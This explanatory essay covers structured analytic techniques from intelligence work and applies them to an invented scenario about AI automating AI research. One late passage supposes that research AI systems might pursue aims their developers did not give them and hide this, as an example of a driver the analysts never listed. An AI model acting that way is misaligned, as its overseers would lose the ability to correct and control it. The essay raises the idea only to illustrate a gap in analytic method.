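# Alternative futures techniques in intelligence analysis and their use on artificial general intelligence

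## What are structured analytic techniques, and why do intelligence services use them?

A structured analytic technique is a step-by-step procedure for reasoning about an intelligence question. The analyst writes down each step so that colleagues and readers can see how the analyst reached the conclusion and where it might be wrong. Intelligence services in the United States, Britain and elsewhere teach dozens of these procedures. Many address questions about the present, such as whether a government is hiding a weapons programme. Four deal with futures that nobody can predict reliably: alternative futures analysis, the cone of plausibility, what-if analysis and high-impact/low-probability analysis.

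Researchers in government, think tanks and legislatures have applied these methods to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Governments classify much of their analysis of AGI, so outsiders have to judge the methods by the published work.

RAND, a US research organisation, wrote in 2016 that intelligence services promote the techniques to make analysis more rigorous, lower the risk of intelligence failure, and let a report's readers follow its reasoning. These aims all rest on a theory about how analysts go wrong.

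### Heuer's argument about mind-sets

The theory comes mostly from Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who drew on cognitive psychology in articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects these articles. Heuer argued that people cannot take in information without some existing picture of how things work, which he called a mind-set or mental model. The picture forms quickly and on little evidence. After that, the analyst fits each new report into it and doesn't notice gradual change.

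Heuer drew his evidence from laboratory studies of perception. In a 1964 experiment, Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter projected out-of-focus pictures of ordinary things (a dog on grass, a fire hydrant, a road junction from the air) and slowly brought them into focus. Viewers who started with a blurrier image, or looked at the blur for longer, needed a sharper picture before they could recognise it. Heuer argued that people make an early guess and keep it until the contradiction becomes too obvious to ignore, because overturning an interpretation takes much more information than forming one.

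Intelligence analysts work in conditions similar to those of the experiment with blurred pictures. They start on a problem when the evidence is thinnest, receive more of it in daily scraps, and face the greatest demand for an explanation within two or three days of an event. Heuer inferred that, if the laboratory result carries over to intelligence work, an analyst who has followed a problem from the beginning may be worse placed to see it clearly than a policymaker who comes to it late. That is a large assumption, because recognising a fire hydrant in a blurred picture is not much like judging whether a government will fall.

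Heuer thought analysts could not empty their minds of assumptions, so he asked them to make their assumptions and reasoning as explicit as they could, so that other people could challenge them. In 1973, for example, many US and Israeli analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had rebuilt its air force. Left unstated, that belief seems like a fact about the Middle East. Once it is written down as an assumption on which the whole judgement rests, a colleague can ask whether Egypt might use ground-based missiles against Israeli aircraft instead, which is what Egypt planned to do.

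### The biases the techniques are meant to counter

Jack Davis, who worked at the CIA for half a century as an analyst, manager and teacher, gathered cases of such errors in an essay that Bruce (2016), in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*, reprinted. His cases, together with the list of biases in the US government's training material, supply the four that matter most here:

- Confirmation bias is the habit of giving weight to evidence that fits one's view and discounting evidence that does not. In October 1973 CIA analysts read Egyptian and Syrian mobilisation as training or defence, and their assessment that war was unlikely reached Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, hours after he had learned that it had begun.
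- Anchoring is adjusting a first estimate too little when new information arrives. An analyst who once put the chance of a coup at 10 per cent moves to 15 after reports that would take a newcomer to 50.
- Mirror imaging is filling the gaps in one's knowledge of other people with what would seem sensible to oneself. In 1962 US analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba, a gamble that looked senseless from Washington.
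- Overconfidence is being surer than one's record or evidence warrants. In August 1978 the CIA's senior political analyst on Iran, who spoke Farsi and had covered the country for more than twenty years, judged that it was not even in a "pre-revolutionary" situation; the shah fell five months later.

The Iranian case also illustrates what Davis called the paradox of expertise. The more analysts have learned about how a country normally works, the harder they find it to accept early signs that it has stopped working that way. Another example came on 9 November 1989, when CIA specialists were explaining to President George H. W. Bush why the Berlin Wall was unlikely to come down soon. An aide interrupted to suggest that he turn on the television, which showed that the Wall was already coming down.

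These anecdotes prove less than they seem to. Davis picked them because the analysts had failed, and he conceded that anecdotes are no substitute for surveys or controlled experiments. He also thought that mind-sets serve analysts well most of the time, because events usually follow precedent. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Davis (1992) defined a mind-set as the distillation of everything an analyst knows about a subject into a framework for judging it. By that definition, a mind-set is hard to distinguish from the expertise that intelligence services hire analysts for.

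Davis doubted that warnings alone would help analysts much. He repeated a comparison with optical illusions, which people still see after being told what they are. A procedure that makes analysts do something different is therefore appealing, but only tests can establish whether it works better than a warning.

### Three families of technique

The best-known official guide is the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, published in March 2009. It covers twelve techniques in three families.

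| Family | Purpose | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Make arguments, assumptions and gaps in the information easier to see | Key assumptions check; quality of information check; indicators or signposts of change; analysis of competing hypotheses |
| Contrarian | Challenge the current view | Devil's advocacy; Team A/Team B; high-impact/low-probability analysis; what-if analysis |
| Imaginative | Produce new perspectives and other possible outcomes | Brainstorming; outside-in thinking; red team analysis; alternative futures analysis |

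High-impact/low-probability analysis and what-if analysis are classed as contrarian techniques because both require analysts to work through an event that the prevailing view treats as unlikely. In high-impact/low-probability analysis, analysts examine how such an event could come about and what its consequences would be. In what-if analysis, they suppose that the event has already happened and explain how. Alternative futures analysis is classed as an imaginative technique. Analysts combine the most important uncertain factors in different ways to build several distinct futures, and they have no single official view to argue against.

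The cone of plausibility, known mainly from British practice, is not among the twelve. Its users project one baseline future from stated assumptions, then change those assumptions to produce alternative futures.

The families overlap somewhat. *A Tradecraft Primer* treats indicators as a separate diagnostic technique, but what-if analysis also produces a list of them. In analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst scores each piece of evidence against every explanation and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This technique is mainly used to explain the present, but it matters for the study of futures because researchers have tested it more than most related techniques.

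### How the techniques became expected practice

The case for reform rested on a long series of surprises. *A Tradecraft Primer* lists seven strategic assumptions that US analysts had failed to challenge, from the 1941 belief that Japan would avoid all-out war to the 2003 belief that Iraq was continuing its weapons of mass destruction programmes. The attacks of 11 September 2001 added to the pressure for reform. Post-mortems dealt mostly with relations between the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation, but RAND, which the US government had asked to interview analysts across the agencies, also considered analysis central.

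Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. Its provisions on analysis fall well short of making structured analytic techniques mandatory, although secondary accounts often say that it did so. Section 1017 required the new Director of National Intelligence to make some person or office responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their products, "as appropriate". Section 1019 created a reviewer of finished intelligence who has no part in producing it. The reviewer should check, among other things, whether analysts had separated their assumptions from the underlying intelligence and had included alternative analyses "where appropriate". Section 1020 provided for an official to hear analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure.

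None of these sections prescribes a step-by-step method. Section 1017 comes closest, giving "red-team analysis" in parentheses as the common name for alternative analysis. The CIA's guide uses that name for one particular technique, in which analysts take an adversary's point of view, but Congress used it for alternative analysis in general. The bill was mainly about reorganisation rather than method. *Senate Report 108-359* (2004), from the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, states that the aim was to turn an organisational structure left over from the Cold War into an integrated one that could deal with terrorism.

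The more detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007 and replaced by *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. Under the directive, analysts "must employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". The term "structured analytic techniques" does not appear in the directive, but this phrase plainly allows them, and many readers think it refers to them.

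The directive is firmer than the act on alternatives. Products should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when the uncertainty is large, when the subject is complex (ODNI's own example is forecasting future trends), or when an unlikely event could have a very large effect. They should state any assumption that supports the argument or fills a gap in the information, explain what follows if it is wrong, and name indicators that would change the judgement. An analyst could do all of this in ordinary prose. Experts at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) also read the directive as describing the qualities analysis should have, not how to carry it out.

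The expectation that analysts will use the techniques comes largely from training and management. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA's guide, told the agency's analysts that they could best meet the new mandates by improving their critical thinking and their use of structured techniques. Bruce, a colleague of Davis, wrote that the techniques had made "alternative" and "challenge" analysis readily available. People who think of the techniques as the normal way to do alternative analysis can easily end up saying that Congress required them.

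Congress has since tightened the training, which still focuses on the directive rather than on any method. A December 2022 law, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2004), provides for dedicated annual training on Directive 203 in every agency. It lapses after five years.

### The working vocabulary

A driver is a factor that analysts expect to shape how a situation develops. The supply of advanced computer chips is an obvious driver for AGI. An assumption is a statement about a driver that the analyst takes as true when building a future, such as "chip production will keep growing at its present rate". Both terms derive from academic ones. In his introduction to Heuer's book, reproduced in *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023), Davis described how the CIA renamed "key variables" as drivers and turned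 hypotheses about them into "linchpin" assumptions, those without which the argument fails.

An indicator is an observable event, named in advance, that is more likely under one future than under another. The release of another popular AI product would be a poor indicator for AGI because it would fit almost any proposed future, so an analyst could learn very little from it about which one is coming.

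A prior is the belief or probability that an analyst holds before the exercise or before new evidence. Davis wrote in a 1992 article that the services pay analysts to have a view on whether X is likelier than Y before they read the day's reports. Suppose an analyst gives a 20 per cent prior to AGI arriving within five years, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then sees an indicator that she had given a 60 per cent chance of appearing if AGI is that close and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. The indicator is three times as likely in the first case, so she multiplies the odds by three and gets 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. If she moves only to 25 per cent, she is anchored to her prior and has given the new evidence too little weight.

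Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. ODNI made it easier to measure by assigning probability ranges to words such as "likely" (55 to 80 per cent) and "very unlikely" (5 to 20 per cent). If an office calls a hundred events "likely" and only forty of them happen, its calibration is poor. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, so a single event is not enough.

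### Why AGI is a hard case

An analyst who studies coups can base a prior probability on how often similar countries have had one. AGI has no past cases to count. Analysts can compare it to electricity or nuclear weapons, but each comparison suggests a different pace and different dangers. There is no historical evidence to show which to use, so the prior depends heavily on the comparison they choose.

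The definition of AGI is also disputed. Some definitions require human-level performance on every intellectual task, others require it only on most economically valuable work, and people disagree about whether physical skills count. Two analysts can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, which makes it hard to choose an indicator that both would accept.

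Analysts also cannot simply defer to specialists, who disagree about how soon AGI will come, by what technical route, and how abruptly. Heuer's worry about early impressions applies to specialists too, because people who settled on a view of AI years ago have seen new evidence arrive gradually, which can make their view harder to revise. Davis defends the expert's mind-set on the grounds that events usually follow precedent, but that defence is weak for AGI, which has no precedent. A study of AGI therefore has to rely more on assumptions than a study of a coup would, and its conclusions depend heavily on how analysts choose them.

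## How do analysts build a set of alternative futures?

Alternative futures analysis differs from the cone of plausibility mainly in that analysts start from the drivers they are least sure about rather than from the future they expect.

An invented example can illustrate both methods. Suppose a minister asks a team of analysts how far AI will have automated AI research at leading companies by the end of 2028, and how rival governments will respond. The team's answers are also invented. The subject matters for AGI because AI systems that do AI research could help produce better ones sooner.

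### Alternative futures analysis, step by step

The team first chooses the focal question. The minister's question is usable because it has a date, a focus on leading companies, and a reader with decisions to make. A team that starts with "What is the future of AI?" cannot tell which forces to leave out, because that question has none of these.

Next the team lists forces that could affect the answer. The College of Policing's *Analytical techniques* (2013), guidance for British police analysts, describes a way of doing this in about an hour with six to eight people. Everyone writes ideas alone, one to a sticky note. A facilitator reads the notes out and puts them on the wall, and nobody may criticise them yet. The group then sorts the notes into themes and throws out duplicates. The minister's team ends up with six forces: the supply of advanced chips, investors' money, how well AI systems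 choose experiments, the cost of training a leading model, how much companies publish, and how well they guard their models against theft.

The team then works out which forces act on which. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes the eight stages of the standard version of this method, which scenario planners call intuitive logics. In the third stage, planners draw arrows between related forces to make a diagram that ends in a single outcome. One of the paper's diagrams ends in the number of deaths from coronavirus, without yet indicating whether that number would go up or down. In the constructed example, chips, money and research skill lead to one outcome, the pace of automation. Training costs, publication and theft lead to another, the number of companies that hold the most capable systems. These two outcomes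 are the candidate drivers.

In the fourth stage, each driver gets two end states, as far apart as the team finds plausible:

- If automation is fast, AI systems run research projects from idea to result, and people only set budgets and approve the goals. If it is slow, AI does most of the coding and runs most of the experiments, but people still choose the problems and judge the results.
- If there are few holders, one or two companies are at least a year ahead of everyone else. If there are many, five or more companies in rival countries are within a few months of each other.

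These pairs leave out intermediate cases. For example, three companies with a six-month lead would fit neither description of the holders, so the team has to accept this gap or add a third state.

A real list would include more than two drivers, so the team ranks them by how much they matter to the question and how uncertain they are, and keeps the top two. The American presidential election of November 2028, for example, matters a great deal, but its date is certain, so it goes into every story as background. The ranking is less reliable than it looks. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde pointed out that scenario planners have written very little about how to conceive of the uncertainty they are ranking. One analyst may call chip supply uncertain because experts disagree about it, and another because she has not looked into it, but their scores are averaged together.

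Crossing the two drivers gives four futures:

| | Few holders | Many holders |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast automation** | *Runaway leader.* Rival governments cannot catch up by spending. They try to bargain, to steal the system or to sabotage it. | *Crowded sprint.* Each government backs its own companies and fears that a pause would only help the others. |
| **Slow automation** | *Long lead.* Rivals have time to catch up and put money into chips, recruitment and espionage. | *Slow spread.* Governments treat AI research as industrial policy, and talks on common rules make some progress. |

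The mixed cells are usually more useful than the other two. The College of Policing illustrates a similar grid, which it calls quadrant crunching, with a prolific protester who is due to leave prison just before an event. Even without a grid, analysts can see that there may be a protest if the protester gets out and others are willing to travel, and that one is less likely if neither is true. The outcome is harder to predict if the protester stays in prison but the others travel anyway.

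For each cell, the team writes a narrative explaining how the world reached that future. The one for *runaway leader* might begin in 2027, when a company finds that its systems pick better experiments than its researchers do. The company stops publishing. Its next two models improve by more than outsiders can explain, and a rival government with nothing comparable learns the reason from a former employee. By mid-2028, that government is offering a treaty while its intelligence service tries to copy the model. Colleagues can challenge each step of the narrative, for example by asking whether the company could stop publishing without its competitors noticing and working out why.

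The team chooses the indicators last. A widening gap, in months, between the leader's result on a hard test and the first rival's matching result would be evidence for the futures with few holders. The share of research projects in which no person chose the experiments would distinguish fast futures from slow ones, although a company can easily keep that figure secret. The team needs at least one indicator for each driver, because the gap in months alone cannot distinguish *runaway leader* from *long lead*.

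The minister might fairly complain that the matrix leaves both halves of the question unanswered. How far AI will have automated research is one of the drivers, so the team has assumed each answer in turn. The team used its own judgement to fill in how rival governments will respond, and another team could have written that the rivals of a runaway leader give in. Although the matrix is not a forecast, it is useful because it clearly shows the minister how the team thinks the response depends on the pace and on the number of holders.

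### Why analysts stop at two drivers

Two drivers are very few for a subject like this one, and the reason for stopping there is arithmetic. If the first driver has m₁ states, the second m₂ and so on up to the nth, the number of combinations is

N = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Two drivers with two states each give 4 futures, three give 8, and five give 32. Five drivers with three states each give 243. Researchers at the US National Intelligence University used fourteen drivers in a study of advanced AI, which give 16,384 combinations even with only two states each. That is too many for analysts to write up as narratives or for a minister to read.

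Morphological analysis lets analysts keep more drivers while reducing the number of combinations. They list the possible states of each driver, compare the states two at a time, and mark the pairs that cannot occur together. They then delete every combination that contains a marked pair. *Designing solutions for uncertain futures* distinguishes such consistency-based approaches from intuitive logics and from a third school that works from trends and their effects on each other.

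Suppose the minister's team adds three drivers to its original two. A rival state either steals the leading model or fails to. Rival governments either can judge how far the leaders have got or cannot. Controls on chip exports either hold or leak. That makes 32 combinations. The team then marks two pairs as inconsistent:

- Few holders and a successful theft, because the thief becomes another holder.
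- Many holders and governments that cannot judge progress, because a government with such a company at home can judge from what that company is doing.

Each marked pair fixes two of the five drivers and leaves three free, so it rules out 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. No combination contains both pairs, because one requires few holders and the other requires many. The team therefore deletes 16 of the 32 combinations, which leaves 16 futures.

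Comparing pairs saves no labour on a problem this small. Five drivers make 10 pairs of drivers, each with 4 pairs of states, so the team has made 40 comparisons to avoid looking at 32 combinations. The method saves much more work on larger problems. With ten drivers of three states each, the team would make 405 comparisons instead of reading through 59,049 combinations.

The team may delete a future that could happen. For example, a state could steal the leading model but lack the chips to run it at any useful scale. There would then have been a successful theft but still only one or two working holders, a combination the team struck out as a contradiction. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, by Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, distinguishes plausibility from consistency, probability and desirability. Analysts may see a contradiction only because they have not thought of how the combination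 could come about, and even a consistent future can be one that nobody has reason to take seriously.

Sixteen futures are still too many to write up, so the team would probably use its judgement to choose four or five that differ on as many drivers as possible.

### Taylor's cone

The cone of plausibility began as a teaching and planning device in the US military. A group in the Department of Defense most likely developed it in late 1986, according to *How to visualise futures studies concepts* (Gall, Vallet and Yannou, 2022). Charles Taylor, a futurist at the US Army War College, was giving talks about it by 1988 and published it in 1990.

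In *Creating Strategic Visions*, Taylor (1990) described a cone with the present at its narrow end and time running upwards. Horizontal slices, which he called focus planes, mark chosen future years. Officers on his course, who were used to planning days or months ahead, each studied a current trend for several weeks and traced its consequences step by step to a plane fifteen years away. Their classmates then criticised the result. A second cone opened backwards into the past so that students could follow the same trend from its origin.

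Taylor placed events that would overwhelm the trends outside the cone and called them wild cards. His 1990 drawing showed a major war, a worldwide depression and a democratic Soviet Union there. Fourteen months after the paper's date, the Soviet Union no longer existed, which was a different event from the one he had drawn but a comparable upheaval. An event's place outside the cone meant only that it did not follow from the trends his students were tracing.

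The fullest version came three years later. Taylor (1993), in *Alternative World Scenarios for a New Order of Nations*, built four scenarios for the Army's planners, each with a version for 2005 and another for 2020. He used four drivers with two states each:

| Scenario | US leaders favour | Industry can surge production | Nationalism abroad | US communities accept bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha: US isolationist | Welfare | No | Rising | No |
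| Bravo: US world peacekeeper | Defence | Yes | Giving way to trade | Yes |
| Charlie: neonationalism | Defence | No | Rising | No |
| Delta: muted multipolar world | Welfare | No | Giving way to trade | No |

Four such drivers have sixteen possible combinations, and Taylor wrote up four. The table shows that these four scenarios are the combinations of just two drivers, the leaders' priorities and the state of nationalism, as in a two-by-two matrix. The other two drivers always move together, so the set doesn't show what would happen if industry were ready for war but towns refused to have bases. Taylor wrote that the four scenarios together mathematically capture any other combination of realistic planning responses. He gave no derivation, and the twelve missing combinations make the claim hard to accept.

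All four scenarios also share a set of background assumptions. Taylor expected most of the former Soviet republics to form three new confederations, because he thought they could not survive alone. The confederations did not form, and this mistake affects all four scenarios. He also ruled out a general war, an economic collapse, a catastrophe, and any scientific breakthrough that gave one nation "the ultimate power of intimidation" over the others. These exclusions were a reasonable way to keep a study of the Army's bases manageable. In the constructed example, the same exclusions could rule out the most extreme versions of *runaway leader* before the team started writing.

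Taylor acknowledged that using the cone does not make a forecast more accurate. He thought it made scenarios more valid and believable, but a procedure that raises belief without raising accuracy can do harm. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that working with several scenarios does improve accuracy, citing his own experience and research. He judged scenarios by whether experts agreed on them or planners found them useful, not by comparing them with later events.

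### The cone as British analysts use it

Gall and colleagues insist that the cone is a picture to use alongside other methods, not a way of making scenarios. British practice differs. The College of Policing lists the cone among its techniques for generating scenarios, says that an analyst can use it alone or in a group, and refers readers for details to a handbook, *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, that only registered users can open. Because the name can mean either a diagram or a procedure, people who disagree about whether the cone "works" may be talking about different things.

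Dhami and Önkal gave a worked example of the procedure in research for which Dhami had British government funding. The example, written before the 2016 referendum, considers what would happen by 2020 if the UK left the European Union in 2017. The analyst chooses the drivers and writes one assumption for each. In this case, the assumptions are that trade with the EU will fall and cost more, trade with other countries will gradually increase, immigration and Britain's influence in the world will both fall significantly, and economic regulation will be lighter.

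Together, the assumptions give the baseline scenario, in which the economy weakens a little and Britain has less influence abroad. The analyst then changes some assumptions to create other scenarios. If Britain gets a free trade deal with the EU and stronger ties elsewhere, it becomes prosperous and respected. If it loses EU trade and has too little bargaining power to make good deals with anyone else, the economy suffers. In the wildcard scenario, Scotland leaves the UK, takes its oil and rejoins the EU.

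Immigration falls in the baseline and in both alternatives. The scenarios differ only over whether lower immigration is good, bad or neutral. Britain actually left the EU later than the example supposed, and net migration then rose to a record. It would be unfair to judge a training example as a forecast, but this one shows how seemingly varied futures can share an untested assumption.

In a related technique called simple scenarios, Dhami and Önkal have the analyst check whether each driver differs between scenarios, and delete or reword any that does not. Immigration failed the check, so they reworded it as "effect of low immigration". The check makes the table tidier by removing drivers that cannot help a reader tell the scenarios apart, but nothing then prompts the analyst to ask whether immigration might rise. A safer rule would be to try the opposite assumption before deleting or rewording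 a driver.

### Possible, plausible and probable

Writers on the future use these three words for different sizes of claim. The usual reference is Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, who drew on a classification from 1978 and on a 1994 drawing of it as a cone, and only later found out that Taylor had used a cone earlier. His classes sit one inside another:

- *Possible* futures might happen, but perhaps only with knowledge that nobody has yet. Voros's example is warp drive. For the minister's question, it could be a discovery that lets anyone train a leading AI system on a laptop.
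- *Plausible* futures could happen given how people now understand the world to work. All four cells of the team's matrix are meant to be plausible.
- *Probable* futures are likely to happen, usually because current trends lead to them.
- The *projected* future is the single one in which present trends simply continue. It corresponds to the baseline in the British procedure.

*Preferable* futures, the ones people want, can fall anywhere in the cone. Voros added a class of *preposterous* futures, outside the possible ones, for ideas that people refuse even to discuss. Futures that nobody has imagined lie beyond the cone. Voros treats every class as a judgement that people make at a particular time. For example, people once considered the first Moon landing preposterous, and it moved through most of the other classes before it happened.

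The classes also change the definition of a wildcard. Taylor put wildcards outside the cone and called them implausible from today's point of view. Voros defines wildcards as low-probability, high-impact events, so only some of his are implausible. His definition better suits a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips, because such a war is easy to explain with what people know today.

Most drawings of the cone widen with time. The British government's guide *The Futures Toolkit* describes a line through the middle where current trends continue, with a range of possible futures that grows around it. The edges mark that range, not a confidence interval, although the drawing looks statistical. By contrast, anyone can check the calibration of a forecaster's 90 per cent intervals, because about nine in ten of the true values should fall inside them. The US National Hurricane Center has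 long sized the cone on its storm maps in a similar way, from its own past errors, so that about two-thirds of them would have fallen inside.

Analysts set the width of a cone of plausibility by judgment rather than from a record of past errors, and they have no such record for AGI. Alberta CoLab's *Cone of Plausibility*, a practitioners' guide, tells the group to define the boundaries of what it "is prepared to consider" possible, so a bold group will draw a wider cone than a cautious group with the same evidence. The edge has no probability attached, so only an event that the group had explicitly left outside the cone can show that the edge was in the wrong place. Gall and colleagues compared fourteen published cones and found that they shared little beyond a straight time axis and a widening range.

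Evidence also suggests that people do not distinguish "plausible" from "probable". Derbyshire and colleagues ran an experiment on the stage in which planners choose end states. They asked people for high and low values for outcomes related to the coronavirus pandemic or the British housing market. The values had to be extreme yet still "probable", extreme yet still "plausible", or "surprising". The "plausible" values did not differ significantly from the "probable" ones, while the "surprising" values were more extreme than either.

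This is awkward for both methods, since planners ask for plausible futures in order to get beyond the likely ones. Derbyshire and colleagues suggest asking for surprising outcomes instead. That change seems easy to make, although a more extreme value is not necessarily a better one. People estimating house prices or deaths can also start from past figures, whereas the automation of AI research has hardly any history, so the wording might matter more or less there.

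### The cone on the same question

The minister's team can now run the British procedure with its original two drivers. The team assumes that automation will be slow, in the sense given earlier, and that there will be many holders, so its baseline is *slow spread*. Changing the first assumption gives *crowded sprint*, and changing the second gives *long lead*. For the wildcard, the team picks a war in 2027 that stops most production of advanced chips. Research slows everywhere, governments seize the chips within their borders, and the companies that already own large stocks of them become more important than the ones with the best researchers.

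The wildcard gives the cone an advantage over the matrix. The team's first list of forces included chip supply, but the matrix covered it only as part of the pace of automation, where a sudden stop in supply looks like just another cause of slow progress. In the cone, the team can include that stop as a separate event.

But the team has left out *runaway leader*, the future in which both assumptions fail. The procedure does not rule out changing two assumptions together, and Dhami and Önkal's example does so. A team that changes them one at a time gets only n + 1 futures from n drivers, plus the wildcard. That covers three of the four combinations with two drivers, and six of the 32 with five.

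Some invented probabilities show how much this can matter. Suppose the team gives each of its two assumptions a 70 per cent chance of holding. If the assumptions are independent, the baseline has a probability of 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7), each of the two alternatives has 21 per cent, and the missing future has 9 per cent. But fast automation might well help the leading company pull away, because it would use its better systems to build the next ones. If fast automation raises the chance of few holders to 70 per cent, the probability of the missing future rises to 21 per cent (0.3 × 0.7). That makes it more than twice as likely as *crowded sprint*, which the team wrote up and which now has a probability of 9 per cent.

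By the same calculation, if a baseline rests on five independent assumptions, each with a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 17 per cent. At least one will probably fail, even though the baseline is more likely than any other single combination.

The matrix includes *runaway leader* whether or not anyone believes in it, which is the best argument for crossing the drivers mechanically. The drawback is that the matrix has no baseline, so a minister can't learn from it what the team expects. People using the cone seem to drift towards a best, a worst and a middle case, a set that Taylor advised against. In an experiment reported in *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility* (Dhami, Wicke and Önkal, 2022), people trained in the technique produced three scenarios on average, which amounted to a baseline, a best case and a worst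 case.

Neither method will produce a future that depends on a driver nobody listed. The team in the example has assumed that a company that holds an AI system controls it. But the systems doing the research might begin to pursue aims that their developers did not give them, and hide it. The number of holders would then matter much less, and rival governments might face a common problem. No combination of fast or slow with few or many produces that future, and morphological analysis would not produce it either, because it uses only the states in the table.

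Adding control as a third driver would double the four futures to eight. The team's original four all assumed that the answer on control was "yes", but nobody wrote this down because nobody noticed the assumption. A wildcard might expose it if someone happened to think of a future without control. The choice of drivers reflects what the analysts already believe, and later steps can only rearrange those beliefs.

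## How do analysts study an event they think unlikely?

The minister's team missed one future because nobody had listed the driver behind it. Analysts also miss futures when they think of an event but judge it too unlikely to be worth their time. What-if analysis and high-impact/low-probability analysis both start with such an event, but they treat the low estimate of its probability differently.

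In what-if analysis, analysts assume that the event has happened and reason back to its causes, setting aside how likely it is. In high-impact/low-probability analysis, they still treat the event as unlikely, but look for ways it could come about, triggers that could set it off, and signs that it is becoming more likely.

### Schelling on Pearl Harbor

The classic argument for studying events that seem unlikely is in the economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of the Japanese attack. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces much of the foreword. Schelling wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", and he described the confusion as circular. A contingency that nobody has studied looks strange, so people assume it is improbable and see no reason to do the study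 that might change their estimate.

Schelling thought the US government expected Japan to act in 1941 but was busy thinking through the moves that seemed obvious. He granted that attacking Pearl Harbor was a long shot for Japan, but so was war with the United States, and once Japan had decided on war, the attack hardly looked reckless. The attack was unlikely overall but much more likely given war. An analyst who asks only whether Japan would bomb Hawaii can miss that much of the improbability comes from an earlier decision, to go to war, which Japan may already have made.

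This argument shows how a low estimate can be baseless, but a baseless estimate isn't necessarily too low. Many unfamiliar events really are improbable, and histories of surprise attacks cover only the ones that happened. In a later paper that SKMurphy also quotes, Wohlstetter herself warned that people looking back remember the true signals and forget the confusion around them.

Analysts also have professional incentives to ignore unlikely events. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) show that judging analysts by their "batting average" rewards them for leaving out the less likely outcome. In their example, an analyst in the spring of 2012 thinks Bashar al-Assad has a 60 per cent chance of surviving the year as Syria's president. If she predicts that he will stay, her expected score is 0.6. If she gives both probabilities and her score is the probability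 she gave to the outcome that occurs, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A declassified CIA paper released in 2016 adds other office pressures, including the wish for consensus and "clean story lines" and the fear of raising false alarms.

### What-if analysis, step by step

In *A Tradecraft Primer*, the CIA recommends what-if analysis for challenging a firm belief that something will not happen, or a forecast that may not deserve the confidence analysts have in it. The analysts:

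1. State the conventional view and pick an outcome that contradicts it and matters too much to dismiss.
2. Assume that this outcome has happened.
3. Choose triggers that could have started it, such as a leader's death or an economic shock.
4. Build a chain of argument, resting on logic as much as on evidence, that explains how it came about.
5. Think backwards along the chain and specify what must have happened at each stage.
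6. Look for other routes to the same outcome.
7. List indicators for each route that would reveal its beginnings.
8. Consider the good and bad consequences of each route, and keep checking the indicators.

The guide's historical example is Yugoslavia in 1990. That October, US agencies issued a joint estimate, *Yugoslavia Transformed* (1990). They forecast with unusual bluntness that Yugoslavia would stop functioning as a federal state within one year and probably dissolve within two, a forecast quoted in CIA's *Unheeded Warning of War*. The agencies also explained why the alternatives would fail. Serbs would block a loose confederation to keep their influence, and voters in the breakaway republics would not tolerate a Serb-dominated attempt to muddle through with the old federal institutions.

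To apply the technique to this estimate, an analyst could suppose that it is October 1992 and Yugoslavia is still one country. At least one of the agencies' reasons must then have been wrong. Perhaps Serbian leaders accepted a confederation because a foreign rescue loan depended on a settlement. Working back from there, the analyst would expect Serbian officials to have stopped obstructing talks by early 1991 and Slovenia and Croatia to have kept paying into the federal budget, and would watch for both signs.

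The agencies were right that Yugoslavia would break up. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and war followed. The main problem was that policymakers ignored the agencies' warning. A well-made what-if analysis would have made Yugoslavia's survival easier to picture without giving readers any reason to expect it.

In January 2023, Nate Huber argued in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, that what-if analysis reduces bias because it shifts analysts' attention from an event's consequences to the indicators and variables that would precede it. The technique does seem to shift their attention this way, but that might not improve their judgment.

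### High-impact/low-probability analysis, step by step

This technique suits a case in which analysts and policymakers agree that an event is unlikely but have hardly considered what it would do. The procedure in *A Tradecraft Primer* shares several steps with what-if analysis, but the analysts reason forwards from the present. They:

1. Define the outcome precisely and explain why its effects justify studying something so unlikely.
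2. Work out one or more plausible routes to it, in as much detail as they can.
3. Add triggers or changes of momentum where these make sense.
4. Ask colleagues with different experience to suggest triggers that the team would not think of.
5. List the indicators that would show events starting down each route.
6. Identify what could deflect a bad outcome or encourage a good one.
7. Review the indicators at regular intervals.

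The guide gives German reunification as one example of an event that analysts once thought improbable. It also lists the 1989 belief that East Germany could not unify with the West against Soviet wishes among strategic assumptions that went unchallenged. The essay by Davis that Bruce reprinted describes an analyst who did challenge this belief. Some months before the Berlin Wall fell, the analyst circulated a draft arguing that the familiar obstacles no longer kept reunification "off the table". Colleagues each asked for small changes, and a senior reviewer then removed nearly all of the argument from the key judgments, where busy readers would have seen it.

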